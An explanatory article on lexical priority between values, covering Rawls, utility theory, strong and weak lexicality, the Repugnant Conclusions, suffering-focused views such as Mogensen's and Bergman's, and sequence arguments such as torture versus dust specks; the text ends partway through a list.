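# Lexical priority between values ("lexicality") in population ethics and suffering-focused ethics

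## What does it mean to give one value lexical priority over another?

One value has lexical priority, or lexicality, over another when no amount of the second can outweigh the first, or at least some fixed amount of the first. Someone who thinks that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death gives avoiding death lexical priority over avoiding headaches. On the opposing Archimedean view, enough of any good or bad can outweigh any amount of another, so some number of headaches would be worse than the death.

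Lexical priority matters most in population ethics and suffering-focused ethics. Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Some population ethicists adopt lexical views to avoid ranking a vast population of barely worthwhile lives above a smaller population of excellent ones. Suffering-focused ethics covers views that give special or foremost priority to preventing suffering, and some of its defenders hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Critics object that lexical views imply an implausible jump somewhere in a series of small steps, and that they lead to absurd choices when outcomes are uncertain.

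### The dictionary order

"Lexical" is short for "lexicographic", which refers to the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "baby" because a comes before b, even though its second letter, z, comes after the a in "baby". Second letters matter only when the first letters are the same.

The same rule orders pairs of numbers in which the first number measures the higher value and the second measures the lower value. (a, b) ranks above (c, d) if a is greater than c, or if a equals c and b is greater than d. For bads, smaller numbers rank higher. If the first number counts deaths and the second counts headaches, then (0, 1,000,000,000), a billion headaches and no deaths, is better than (1, 0), one death and no headaches. But (3, 10) is better than (3, 11), because the deaths are equal and there are fewer headaches. The lower value therefore matters only when options are equal on the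 higher one.

The stock example in the literature is the lexical priority of lives over headaches. Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that Judith Jarvis Thomson called this priority obviously true and that several writers treat it as part of common-sense morality, while Alastair Norcross has argued against it.

Two properties of rankings come up repeatedly in the debate. A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, one is better or the two are equally good. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. The dictionary order has both properties. It is complete because any two pairs differ in the first entry, tie there and differ in the second, or are identical. To see that it is transitive, suppose that A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, and take the first entry on which the three are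 not all equal. On that entry, A cannot be behind B, nor B behind C, so A is ahead of C and therefore better overall. If there is no such entry, the three are identical. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, proves this for longer sequences of criteria too.

Lexicality is therefore a different thing from incomparability. A person who cannot say whether a death is worse than a million headaches has an incomplete ranking, whereas a lexical ranking gives a verdict every time. (Completeness is itself open to dispute: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require it.)

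### Rawls and the ranking of principles

John Rawls gave the idea its current name in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. Any theory with more than one principle raises the question of what people should do when the principles conflict. Rawls (1999) calls this the priority problem. Classical utilitarians avoid it by having only one principle, utility. Intuitionists, in Rawls's sense, accept several principles and balance them by judgment, with no further rule. Rawls thought this left "half a conception" of justice, since people who weigh the same principles differently in effect hold different conceptions, and have no way to settle the disagreement by argument.

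A lexical order lets a theory keep several principles without weighing them against each other. Society must satisfy the first before it moves on to the second. Rawls put equal liberty before the principle governing social and economic inequalities, so no economic gain could justify unequal liberty. The priority rule he gives later in the book, reprinted in the teaching handout *Rawls's Principles of Justice*, still allows liberty to be limited for the sake of liberty. A less extensive liberty must strengthen the whole system of liberties that everyone shares, and an unequal liberty must be acceptable to those who have less of it.

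Rawls granted that lexical priority "appears to offend our sense of moderation and good judgment". He thought the earlier principles must have limited application and set definite requirements that people can fulfil, or the later ones would never apply. Equal liberty meets this condition because a society might secure it and then turn to other things. If the principle of utility came first, there would always be more utility to pursue, and the principles below it would never apply. Even for justice, Rawls thought that a lexical order could not in general be strictly correct, only an illuminating approximation under special conditions.

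Rawls's warning about principles also applies to values. Happiness would be a poor choice for the top-ranked value, because there is always more of it to promote. Preventing extreme suffering fits his condition somewhat better, because the task is complete once none is left. But if people can always do a little more to prevent it, lower-ranked values will rarely affect what they should do.

### Older examples

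Rawls observed that moral philosophers had used lexical orders long before anyone discussed them as such. His clearest case is Francis Hutcheson, who held in 1755 that higher kinds of pleasure may be worth more than lower ones, however intense and long-lasting the lower ones are. John Stuart Mill's account of higher pleasures is similar. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, says that on the standard reading Mill ranked intellectual pleasures above merely sensory ones regardless of quantity. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz have argued that Mill's kind of superiority does not require any pleasure to be infinitely better than another. Riley (2008), in *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part I*, replies that it does for a hedonist, who values only pleasure.

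Holding a lexical view doesn't require being a hedonist or any sort of utilitarian either. Huemer also cites Cardinal Newman, who thought a single venial sin worse than any amount of worldly suffering, and Derek Parfit, who suggested that losing one of the best things in life would be a change for the worse even if it brought great net benefit. In Parfit's example, no quantity of lesser music could compensate for the loss of Mozart's. Newman and Parfit shared this view of the structure of value, though they agreed on almost nothing about what is valuable.

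In an introductory essay on value lexicality, Simon Knutsson distinguishes lexicality between goods, lexicality between bads, and lexicality of bads over goods. Mill and Parfit compared goods, and Newman compared bads. A suffering-focused writer who says that no happiness can compensate for torture gives a bad lexical priority over all goods.

### Values and duties

Priority between duties is easy to confuse with priority between values. According to Huemer, Immanuel Kant held that one must keep one's promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that one must never knowingly punish an innocent person. These claims are about what an agent may do, whereas the claim that one death is worse than any number of headaches belongs to axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than others.

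Lexical priority between values and lexical priority between duties can have opposite implications. Suppose an official could prevent five wrongful punishments by knowingly punishing one innocent person. If the punishment of innocents is simply a bad with lexical priority over lesser bads, one such punishment is better than five, and the official has reason to go ahead. On Anscombe's view, the official must refuse. Smith describes a related possibility, in which someone thinks that enough headaches would be worse in total than a death but still holds that we are morally obliged to inflict the headaches rather than the death, because acting morally does not always mean minimizing total disvalue. This person accepts lexical priority between duties but not between values. Debates in population ethics are mostly about priority between values.

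### Lexical orders and numerical utility

Economists and decision theorists usually represent a ranking by a utility function, which gives each option a single real number, higher for better options. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu showed that the dictionary order on the plane has no such function. Dean gives a short proof in the lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2*.

Let the first entry be any real number, and suppose some function u puts all the pairs in the right order. For each number a, the pair (a, 2) ranks above (a, 1), so there is a gap on the number line between u(a, 1) and u(a, 2). If b is even slightly greater than a, then (b, 1) ranks above (a, 2), so b's gap lies entirely above a's. Every real number therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there must be a different fraction for every real number. But all the fractions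 can be arranged in a single list, and no list can contain all the real numbers, so u cannot exist.

The proof requires the first entry to vary continuously. Deaths come in whole numbers, so a utility function can represent an order that puts deaths before headaches. Suppose the first headache subtracts 1 point, the second a half, the third a quarter and so on, while each death subtracts 2. Any number of headaches together subtracts less than 2 points, so the scores reproduce the dictionary order exactly. Representing this order with single numbers becomes a problem only when outcomes are uncertain.

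The standard theory of choice under risk comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state it as three axioms about preferences between gambles:

- Order: the ranking of gambles is complete and transitive.
- Independence: if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third gamble.
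- Continuity (also called the Archimedean axiom): if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking meets all three if and only if we can assign numbers to outcomes so that better gambles always have higher expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

Let A be an outcome in which nobody is hurt, B one headache and C one death. Continuity implies that, for some chance of death, a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose that avoiding any chance of death, however small, takes priority over avoiding headaches. Then every gamble with a chance of death above zero is worse than B. If the chance is zero, the gamble is the same as A, which is better than B. No gamble between A and C is therefore exactly as good as B, so continuity fails.

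A lexical ordering can still satisfy the other axioms. If one gamble carries a smaller chance of death than another, mixing both with the same third gamble shrinks the difference in proportion but cannot reverse it. If the chances of death are equal, the same reasoning applies to the headaches.

However, a lexical ranking of outcomes that are certain does not by itself violate continuity. With the shrinking disvalues assigned to headaches above, a 50% chance of death has an expected disvalue of 1, the same as one certain headache, and all three axioms hold. Smith considers this option and objects that it values different people's wellbeing differently, since the tenth sufferer's headache counts for far less than the first's. Those who reject that result and want the priority of lives to extend to risks of death have to give up continuity.

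How serious a drawback that is depends on why people accepted the axiom. Blume and colleagues report the criticism that theorists adopted it more for mathematical convenience than because it describes how people choose. Smith doubts that every viable theory of value must satisfy it, because many people would refuse to risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, however small the risk.

According to Suppes's (1955) review of *Decision Processes*, the 1954 volume that also contained Debreu's result, Melvin Hausner dropped the Archimedean postulate and proved a representation theorem in terms of vector spaces. Each gamble receives a list of expected utilities, one for each level of value, instead of a single number, and the lists are compared in dictionary order. Blume and colleagues illustrate the idea with an investor who first minimizes the probability of bankruptcy and then, among investments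 that tie on that, maximizes expected wealth. Giving bankruptcy a value of minus infinity would not produce the same ranking, because any chance of bankruptcy would then be infinitely bad, and a 20% risk would count as no worse than a 1% risk.

### Strong and weak lexicality

So far, a single death has been enough to outweigh any number of headaches. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguish that relation from a weaker one. Under strong lexicality, one unit of the higher value outweighs any number of units of the lower, whereas weak lexicality requires only that some sufficient number of units of the higher value do so. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call these relations strong and weak "superiority", and Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, uses "inferiority" for bads.

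A numerical example shows the difference between weak and strong lexical priority. Suppose each extremely bad life has a disvalue of 1, and n mildly bad lives have a combined disvalue of 2.5n/(n + 1,000), which keeps rising with n but never reaches 2.5. Then 667 mildly bad lives are worse than one extremely bad life, and 4,001 are worse than two, but no number of them is worse than three. Extremely bad lives therefore have weak lexical priority over mildly bad ones, but not strong priority, which would require one extremely bad life to be worse than any number of mildly bad ones.

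Every value in this example is an ordinary finite number, so an evaluator could use expected utility and satisfy the continuity axiom, which concerns probabilities. The example does violate the Archimedean view, which concerns amounts of a good or bad. Writers use "Archimedean" for both, but a theory can reject one and accept the other.

Strong lexicality implies weak lexicality, but as *Weak Superiority Collapses into Strong Superiority* notes, the reverse does not follow from the definitions alone. For whole lives, it does follow if we add separability, the condition that the ranking of two populations does not depend on people who exist and fare the same in both. Separability is attractive because it lets us compare two policies without first finding out how many people suffered in distant centuries. Adding up each level of value separately and comparing the totals in dictionary order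 satisfies separability, since people who fare the same in both populations add the same amounts to both sets of totals.

Under the levelling-off formula, the ranking depends on how many other lives exist. In an otherwise empty world, 667 mildly bad lives are worse than one extremely bad life. If 10,000 mildly bad lives already exist in both outcomes, another 667 add only about 0.013 to the total, and adding the one extremely bad life is far worse.

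In general, anyone who accepts weak lexicality between lives, together with separability and transitivity, must also accept strong lexicality. Suppose strong lexicality fails, so that one extremely bad life is no worse than some number N of mildly bad lives. By separability, we can add the same lives to both sides without changing the comparison. Adding an extremely bad life shows that two extremely bad lives are no worse than one extremely bad life and N mildly bad lives. Adding N mildly bad lives to the original comparison shows that one extremely bad life and N mildly bad lives are no worse than 2N mildly bad lives. By transitivity, two extremely bad lives are no worse than 2N mildly bad ones. The same steps work for any number of extremely bad lives, so no number of them is worse than every number of mildly bad lives, and weak lexicality fails too.

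The argument does not apply to priorities that arise within a single life, because separability between people does not limit how the badness of different moments in one person's life combines. Vinding describes a view on which a certain duration of torment is worse than any duration of stubbed-toe pain, though one second of torment is not. On one version of this view, the torment must be continuous and happen to the same person.

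## Why do some population ethicists and suffering-focused writers adopt lexical views?

Population ethicists mostly adopt lexical views in response to a problem that Derek Parfit raised in 1984 for totalism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being. Suppose an excellent life has a value of 100 and a life barely worth living has a value of 1. Ten billion excellent lives add up to a trillion, so under totalism any population of more than a trillion lives barely worth living is better. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the general result that, for any number of excellent lives, some much larger number of lives barely worth living would be better.

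Some totalists reply that we underrate lives barely worth living, and that even comfortable lives in rich countries may be no better. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, points out that this reply makes another implication of totalism harder to accept. This is the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that for any number of horrible lives, some number of lives just short of being worth living would be worse. If comfortable Westerners' lives are barely worth living, lives just short of that may be only slightly worse than theirs. Yet totalism implies that enough of these slightly worse lives would be worse than billions of people being tortured all their lives.

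Lexical views can avoid both conclusions while keeping separability. A theory that avoids them by letting each extra life count for less, as the levelling-off formula does, violates separability.

### Adding pairs instead of single numbers

Totalism leads to these conclusions only if a single real number measures the value of each life. With real numbers, enough small positive values always add up to more than any large one. In 2000 Philip Kitcher described lexical totalism, which avoids this, though he did not endorse it. Each life gets two numbers, one for important goods (friendship and knowledge, perhaps) and one for trivial goods such as mild pleasures. We add up each number separately across a population, then rank populations by their totals for important goods, using the totals for trivial goods only to break ties.

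Suppose an excellent life has the value (5, 20) and a life barely worth living has the value (0, 1). Ten excellent lives total (50, 200), and a billion lives barely worth living total (0, 1,000,000,000). The ten excellent lives are better because 50 is greater than 0, and no increase in the second number can change that. Similarly, suppose a horrible life has the value (−5, −20) and a life just short of being worth living has the value (0, −1). Ten horrible lives total (−50, −200), which is worse than the (0, −1,000,000,000) total for a billion lives just short of being worth living. This ordering avoids both repugnant conclusions, although every life still adds its full value to the total.

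Nebel supports the two numbers with a case about a single life. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million years of knowledge, love and pleasure with the life of an oyster-like creature that feels slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart accepted that the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough. Many people find that hard to believe, and a natural explanation is that the oyster never gets any of the goods that make the human life excellent. The same explanation fits people's reluctance to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

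Lexical totalism also has a more technical attraction, which is that it may avoid Gustaf Arrhenius's impossibility theorems. These show that no theory can satisfy certain short lists of plausible conditions on ranking populations. One such condition is that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, noticed that the proofs assume a finite number of slight steps leads from any welfare level to any other. This may be false if welfare levels are pairs of numbers, with the important number first and the trivial one second. Slight reductions in the trivial number lead from (1, 0) to (1, −1), (1, −2) and so on, but never to a life whose important number is 0. If every loss of an important good is more than slight, the theorems do not apply.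 Thomas (2018), in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, also argues that Arrhenius could not take this assumption for granted. The escape may not extend to risky choices, for which *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* reworks the theorems.

If the important goods can come in arbitrarily small amounts, lexical totalism still implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, 50,001 lives at (0.001, 0) total slightly more than 50 on the important dimension, and so are better than ten excellent lives. Nebel suggests that the important good might instead be all-or-nothing, such as living autonomously, or might require a combination of things that only a fairly good life could contain. A hedonist who thinks that pleasures differ only in amount can accept neither suggestion.

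### Nebel's threshold ordering

Dictionary order gives excellent lives strong lexical priority, so a single excellent life is better than any number of barely worthwhile ones. Nebel considers this too extreme and would prefer weak lexicality. But weak lexicality implies strong lexicality if the ranking is complete, transitive and separable, so Nebel gives up completeness.

The new ordering uses two thresholds. The first, Δ, is an amount of important good, and a gain larger than Δ outweighs any trivial loss. The second, δ, sets the rate at which smaller important gains can make up for trivial losses. A population with totals (i₁, t₁) is at least as good as one with totals (i₂, t₂) if and only if either:

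- i₁ − i₂ > Δ; or
- i₁ ≥ i₂, and either t₁ ≥ t₂ or (i₁ − i₂)/(t₂ − t₁) > Δ/δ.

Suppose Δ is 10 and δ is 1,000, so that each unit of important gain makes up for a trivial loss of just under 100. One excellent life at (5, 20) is better than 500 barely worthwhile lives at (0, 1), because the trivial loss is 480 and five important units can make up for almost 500. Against 1,000 such lives the loss is 980, which is too much, so the excellent life is not at least as good. But the 1,000 lives are not at least as good either, because their important total is lower, so the two populations are unranked. Three excellent lives have an important total of 15, which exceeds Δ, so they are better than any number of barely worthwhile lives.

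Without δ, an important gain smaller than Δ could not outweigh any trivial loss, and one excellent life would not be better than as few as 21 barely worthwhile ones.

Nebel supports the gaps in the ranking with an example about Beatles albums. Neither *Revolver* nor *Rubber Soul* seems better than the other, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, adding one great song to *Revolver* would make it better than *Rubber Soul*, and it wouldn't necessarily. The gaps also allow someone to choose either option when they can spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or cure a vast number of minor headaches. But curing the headaches is wrong if they could instead spare the prisoner a full year of torture.

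However, the whole construction depends on incomplete rankings, and Nebel has since developed "serious doubts" that values can be incommensurable in this way. If they cannot be, lexical totalists must return to strong lexicality. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley raises a related difficulty that belongs with the sequence arguments.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

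Arrhenius also described a harsher version of Parfit's conclusion, called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It states that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one made up of terrible lives and enough barely good ones. Rozas (2024) gives an example in *Cómo no evitar la conclusión muy repugnante*. A million people at welfare level 80 have a total welfare of 80 million. A million people at −80 and 999 million at 1 have a total welfare of 919 million, so the second population is better according to totalism.

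Lexical totalism avoids this if terrible and barely good lives lack the higher goods, but Rozas denies that they must. A person could suffer from an agonizing chronic illness from birth to death and still hear more great music than anyone in the excellent population. If higher goods settle the ranking, a population of such people could rank above the excellent one.

The objection works against theories that count higher goods at the top level and place all suffering below, but not against the pairs above, in which agony makes the important number negative. A million lives at −5 and any number at 0 have a negative important total, which is worse than the total for any population of excellent lives. Rozas accepts that a theory can escape by using the net lexical value of a life. Rozas's example is a view that ranks populations by their best-off member, which has the absurd result that one slightly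 better life could make up for any number of terrible ones. Adding up net values avoids that result. To get this benefit, though, a lexical totalist has to put severe suffering on the same level as the highest goods, which already gives that suffering lexical priority over ordinary pleasures.

Others doubt that any theory can avoid repugnance. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson show that every candidate ranking of populations implies some repugnant conclusion under a broader definition of the term. Ajantaival (2022), in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*, replies that some of these conclusions are much worse than others. On the views Ajantaival defends, nothing has positive value except as relief from something bad, so no amount of happiness can justify creating terrible lives. The lexical version of these views does imply that any amount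 of barely bearable suffering is acceptable if it reduces the number of people whose suffering is unbearable. Ajantaival finds this easier to accept, but the comparison assumes that failing to create happy lives is not repugnant, which many population ethicists would dispute.

### Priority for extreme suffering

Suffering-focused writers usually start from suffering itself rather than from Parfit's problem. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld gives lexical priority to preventing extreme suffering of a certain intensity and duration. He draws on William James's thought experiment, which repels most readers, in which millions of people live in permanent happiness on condition that one person lives a life of lonely torment.

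In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) doubts that this reaction supports lexical priority. Mogensen discusses a later version, Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of a child in a cellar. Readers may object because the citizens use the child as a means to their own happiness, but that objection concerns duties rather than which outcome is better. To separate the two, Mogensen moves the child to a distant country, where the city's happiness no longer depends on her suffering but rescuing her would still destroy it. Mogensen then no longer feels that the happiness is insufficient to outweigh her suffering, whereas Mayerfeld says that the original intuition survives this kind of change. Because they disagree about the case that isolates the question, the example is weak evidence for lexical priority.

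Any such view needs a lexical threshold. Brian Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering, and Vinding propose that suffering passes the threshold when the sufferer cannot, at that moment, consent to its continuing for the sake of any benefit. One attraction of this criterion is that it relies on the judgment of the person who knows best what the suffering is like. However, people sometimes say afterwards that an ordeal was worth it, so its defenders need a reason to trust the earlier judgment over the later one.

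The philosopher Toby Ord criticized lexical forms of negative utilitarianism in a 2013 essay. On the simplest form, no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, even a pinprick. Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism avoids that result by giving priority only to suffering beyond some point. Ord objected that two almost identical amounts of suffering would then differ enormously in moral importance. Knutsson replied that Ord had neglected much of the philosophical literature in favour of such views and made the case against them look stronger than it is. The sequence arguments also concern whether a small difference in suffering can matter so much.

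### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen derives lexical threshold negative utilitarianism from premises that say nothing about suffering outweighing happiness without limit. The argument assumes that the ranking of populations is complete, transitive and separable, and adds two further premises:

- No Reverse Repugnant Conclusion: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives just short of being worth living.
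- Always outweighable: whatever good lives we add to a population, adding enough bad lives along with them makes the outcome worse than adding nobody, even if each bad life is only just not worth living.

The proof has four steps.

1. The first premise gives tortured lives weak lexical priority over mildly bad ones. Because the ranking is complete, transitive and separable, that priority must also be strong, so one tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad lives.
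2. Take any number of good lives, however excellent. By the second premise, there is some number n of mildly bad lives such that adding both groups is worse than adding nobody.
3. Replace the n mildly bad lives with one tortured life. By step 1 and separability, the outcome gets worse still.
4. By transitivity, adding all the good lives and the one tortured life is worse than adding nobody.

Steps 2 to 4 extend torture's priority over mild suffering to a priority over happiness. The conclusion is that no amount of happiness in other lives can compensate for lifetime suffering that is severe enough.

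Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, but examines what someone would have to accept to avoid it. Mogensen cannot take giving up transitivity seriously, and giving up separability would make our choices depend on the welfare of people in ancient Egypt. Giving up completeness is more plausible but achieves little. Even without completeness, the argument shows that some fixed number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, cannot be compensated for. On one estimate, the expected number of future people is 10^28, so ten billion would be one in a billion billion of them.

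Anyone who rejects the first of the two further premises can accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as totalists do. Mogensen notes that the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson cannot see what is repugnant about it.

Anyone who instead rejects the claim that bad lives can always outweigh good ones must say that some lives are good enough to justify any number of mildly bad ones. Lexical totalism implies this because it gives very good lives lexical priority over mild suffering. An excellent life at (5, 20) together with n lives at (0, −1) totals (5, 20 − n), which is above (0, 0) however large n is. Torture no longer has priority over all happiness, since two excellent lives can compensate for a horrible life at (−5, −20).

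Mogensen thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to this premise, which could determine whether the world is good on balance. Very many animals die soon after birth, and their lives may be slightly bad. If enough slightly bad lives always outweigh good ones, there could easily be enough of these animals to make the world bad on balance.

*Non-Archimedean population axiologies* (Baker 2025) shows that giving lexical priority only to very good lives leads to a conclusion Baker regards as absurd. Suppose some number of heavenly lives is better than any number of barely good ones, and enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of barely bad ones. The heavenly lives can then outweigh any number of barely bad lives. If hellish lives have no lexical priority over barely bad ones, the heavenly lives can also outweigh any number of hellish lives. The most plausible lexical view Baker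 considers gives priority to both heavenly and hellish lives and lets them offset each other, but it implies that one heavenly life alongside ten trillion barely bad ones would not be a bad outcome.

### Must utilitarians accept that happiness can offset all suffering?

The writer Aaron Bergman argues that lexical priority for extreme suffering is compatible with utilitarianism. Bergman lists five utilitarian premises: that whether an action is right depends on its consequences, that only pleasure and suffering matter, that everyone's welfare counts equally, that the value of an outcome comes from adding up individual welfare, and that more welfare is always better. None of these premises implies that welfare lies on a single number line.

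Bergman's counterexample gives each outcome a pair (S, H), where S counts instances of catastrophic suffering and H measures everything else. We add pairs entry by entry and rank outcomes first by smaller S, then by larger H. This ranking is impartial and additive, yet no increase in H can make up for an increase of one in S. The logical claim is correct as long as "adding up" does not mean adding real numbers. It shows only that a utilitarian may hold a lexical view, and leaves open whether any suffering is bad enough to justify one.

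Bergman supports that stronger claim with a thought experiment about a perfectly rational being who knows exactly what every experience is like, cares only about its own pleasure and suffering, and will live every life in the outcome it chooses. Its self-interest therefore coincides with what a utilitarian should want. The being can have any amount of happiness if it first undergoes 70 years of the worst conceivable torture. Bergman would refuse, and believes the being would too.

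Bergman presents the thought experiment as evidence rather than proof. Critics have answered that the being might reasonably accept. They also point out that ten billion years of bliss and vastly longer periods feel much the same when we imagine them. A refusal may therefore reflect our inability to picture the finite amount of bliss that would be enough, rather than show that no amount would be.

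*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* raises a harder case, which compares one person in extreme suffering with a billion people whose suffering falls just short of it. A lexical view based on intensity implies that the billion should suffer, however many people we add. The essay concludes that such a view favours much more total suffering for no benefit. Bergman replies that this begs the question, because the dispute is about which outcome contains more suffering in the sense that matters. That answers the objection about totals, but the choice still looks wrong to many people. Bergman also argues that the happiness needed to compensate for suffering rises without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold. After further discussion of such cases, Bergman became less confident that some suffering cannot be compensated for.

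Moving the threshold from the intensity of suffering to its total amount does not help. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* notes that stepping on a toy brick could then push total suffering over the threshold and outweigh joy for millions. Whether a small pain was worth a treat could also depend on whether someone broke a leg 10,000 years ago, which violates separability.

### Would extinction be better?

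If no happiness can compensate for one tortured life, and the future will almost certainly contain such lives, it seems better that nobody lives after us. Mogensen considers this the greatest drawback of lexical threshold negative utilitarianism and offers two replies. First, the threshold might be suffering so extreme that we cannot be sure anyone will ever experience it. Second, an axiology ranks outcomes but does not determine what we should do, so we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity even if an empty future would be better.

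Bergman points out that ordinary utilitarianism also favours extinction if the future is bad enough. If the only alternative were a thousand people tortured forever, with no happiness anywhere, a painless end would seem preferable. Bergman adds that nobody can end all sentient life. Killing every human would leave wild animals, and life might evolve again or exist elsewhere. Uncertainty about ethics, cooperation with people who hold other values, and special caution about irreversible acts also count against trying.

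Most of these replies concern what people should do, and do not change the judgment that an empty future would be better than one with trillions of wonderful lives and a single tortured one. Baker finds this judgment hard to accept, but someone convinced by Bergman's thought experiment already accepts it. Mogensen's point about the depth of the threshold addresses the value of the future, but it helps only if someone with a lexical view can disregard a small enough chance of torture, and Bergman thinks they cannot.

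## Do sequence arguments refute lexical priority?

Wherever a lexical threshold lies, some suffering falls just short of it. Sequence arguments, also called spectrum or continuum arguments, start from that fact and conclude that there is no threshold at all. They have three premises:

1. For any amount of any suffering, some larger amount of slightly milder suffering would be worse.
2. A finite number of these slight steps leads from torture down to mild discomfort.
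3. "Worse than" is transitive.

It follows that, for any amount of torture, some amount of mild discomfort would be worse.

*Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) gives the example of a person burning at 500 degrees Celsius for a day. Ten days at 490 degrees seems worse, and 100 days at 480 degrees seems worse still. Each step lowers the temperature by 10 degrees and multiplies the time by ten, so 45 steps lead to 10^45 days at 50 degrees. If every step makes things worse, those 10^45 days are worse than the day at 500 degrees.

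The steps must not keep shrinking. If the temperature fell by 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, it would never drop below 480. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* discusses Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve's objection that an early version of the argument, by Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, was invalid for this reason. Fixed steps of 10 degrees avoid the problem.

Vinding objects instead that the example confuses a stimulus with an experience. Fifty degrees may feel merely uncomfortable at first, but it would become much worse over time. Someone could therefore accept that 10^45 days at 50 degrees is worse than a day at 500, and still deny that any number of merely uncomfortable moments is worse than that day. This is a fair criticism of the example, but we can restate the argument in terms of experiences and give each moment to a different person, so that nobody's suffering builds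 up.

### Torture and dust specks

The version best known among rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning and decision-making, spreads the suffering over many people in this way. In *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, posted on 30 October 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether it would be better to torture one person for 50 years or to put a dust speck into the eye of each of 3^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. Yudkowsky favoured torturing the one person.

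People's intuitions about the bare question conflict, and a sequence argument gives a reason to side with Yudkowsky that the dust specks are worse. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) relies on transitivity and a premise called Replacement, which says that for any pain, enough slightly milder pains are worse. Defenders of this conclusion often add that the intuition against torture is unreliable because nobody can picture 3^^^3 people. But the later steps of a sequence also involve numbers that nobody can picture, so our intuitions about those steps are open to the same doubt.

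### Accepting a sharp step

The most direct reply is to deny the first premise at one point in the series. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem defends an absolute threshold between "discomfort" and "genuine pain". Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, describes such a threshold as abrupt in value but gradual in intensity. In Vinding's toy model, one brain circuit produces discomfort and another genuine pain. As a stimulus grows stronger, the second circuit starts to fire very slightly, which adds a new dimension of badness.

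Vinding points out that most theories already include one step like this. For a hedonist, no number of neutral experiences is as bad as one slightly unpleasant experience, even though the two feel almost the same. But neutral experiences have no badness to add up, while every moment of discomfort has some. The comparison shows that a tiny change in feeling can make a lexical difference, but not that it can do so between two bad experiences.

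Klocksiem's threshold is also too low to support the usual judgment that torture is worse than any amount of mild pain. Torture and mild genuine pain both lie above the threshold, so enough mild pain could still be worse than torture. Vinding suggests a further threshold between genuine pain and unbearable suffering, but proponents would then have to defend a second sharp step.

Bergman tries to make the step less abrupt by describing how much happiness would compensate for suffering of each intensity. Suppose the threshold is at intensity 10, and compensating for suffering of intensity s takes 1/(10 − s) units of happiness. Intensity 9 takes 1 unit, 9.9 takes 10 and 9.99 takes 100. The amount rises without limit as s approaches 10, and at 10 no amount is enough, so the required happiness never jumps from a modest number to infinity. Bergman thinks the radical part of the view is this steep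 rise below the threshold, where compensating for some suffering would already take a number of happy lives too large to write down.

Critics have asked why the curve should rise without limit rather than level off at some enormous number. Even if it does rise without limit, it doesn't help with the earlier case of one person in extreme suffering and a billion people just short of it. A million people at intensity 9.999 require a billion units of happiness to outweigh their suffering, and any larger number of people still requires a finite amount. One person at intensity 10 is therefore still worse than any number of people at 9.999.

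One critic's version of the case adds happiness. The first option is 70 years of torture beyond the threshold, followed by two trillion happy human and pig lives. The second shortens the torture by an hour but replaces the happy lives with two trillion lives of suffering just below the threshold. Bergman's view seems to favour the second option. Bergman replied that suffering just below the threshold might feel radically different from suffering at it. He conceded, however, that if the two feel nearly the same, the case more or less disproves the claim that some suffering cannot be compensated for.

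### Lexical priority between the ends but not between neighbours

The worst bad in a series can have strong lexical priority over the mildest even if no bad in the series has strong priority over the next. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that such a series can be constructed wherever one bad has weak but not strong priority over another. Vinding illustrates the result with a case in which it takes three units of a bad to outweigh any amount of a lesser one. For example, three seconds of torment might be worse than any number of stubbed toes, while a thousand stubbed toes are worse than one second of torment. The series then runs from three seconds of torment to two seconds, one second and one stubbed toe.

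Three seconds of torment have strong priority over the stubbed toe, but no item has strong priority over the next:

- Two lots of two seconds add up to four seconds, which is worse than three.
- Three lots of one second add up to three seconds, which is worse than two.
- A thousand stubbed toes are worse than one second.

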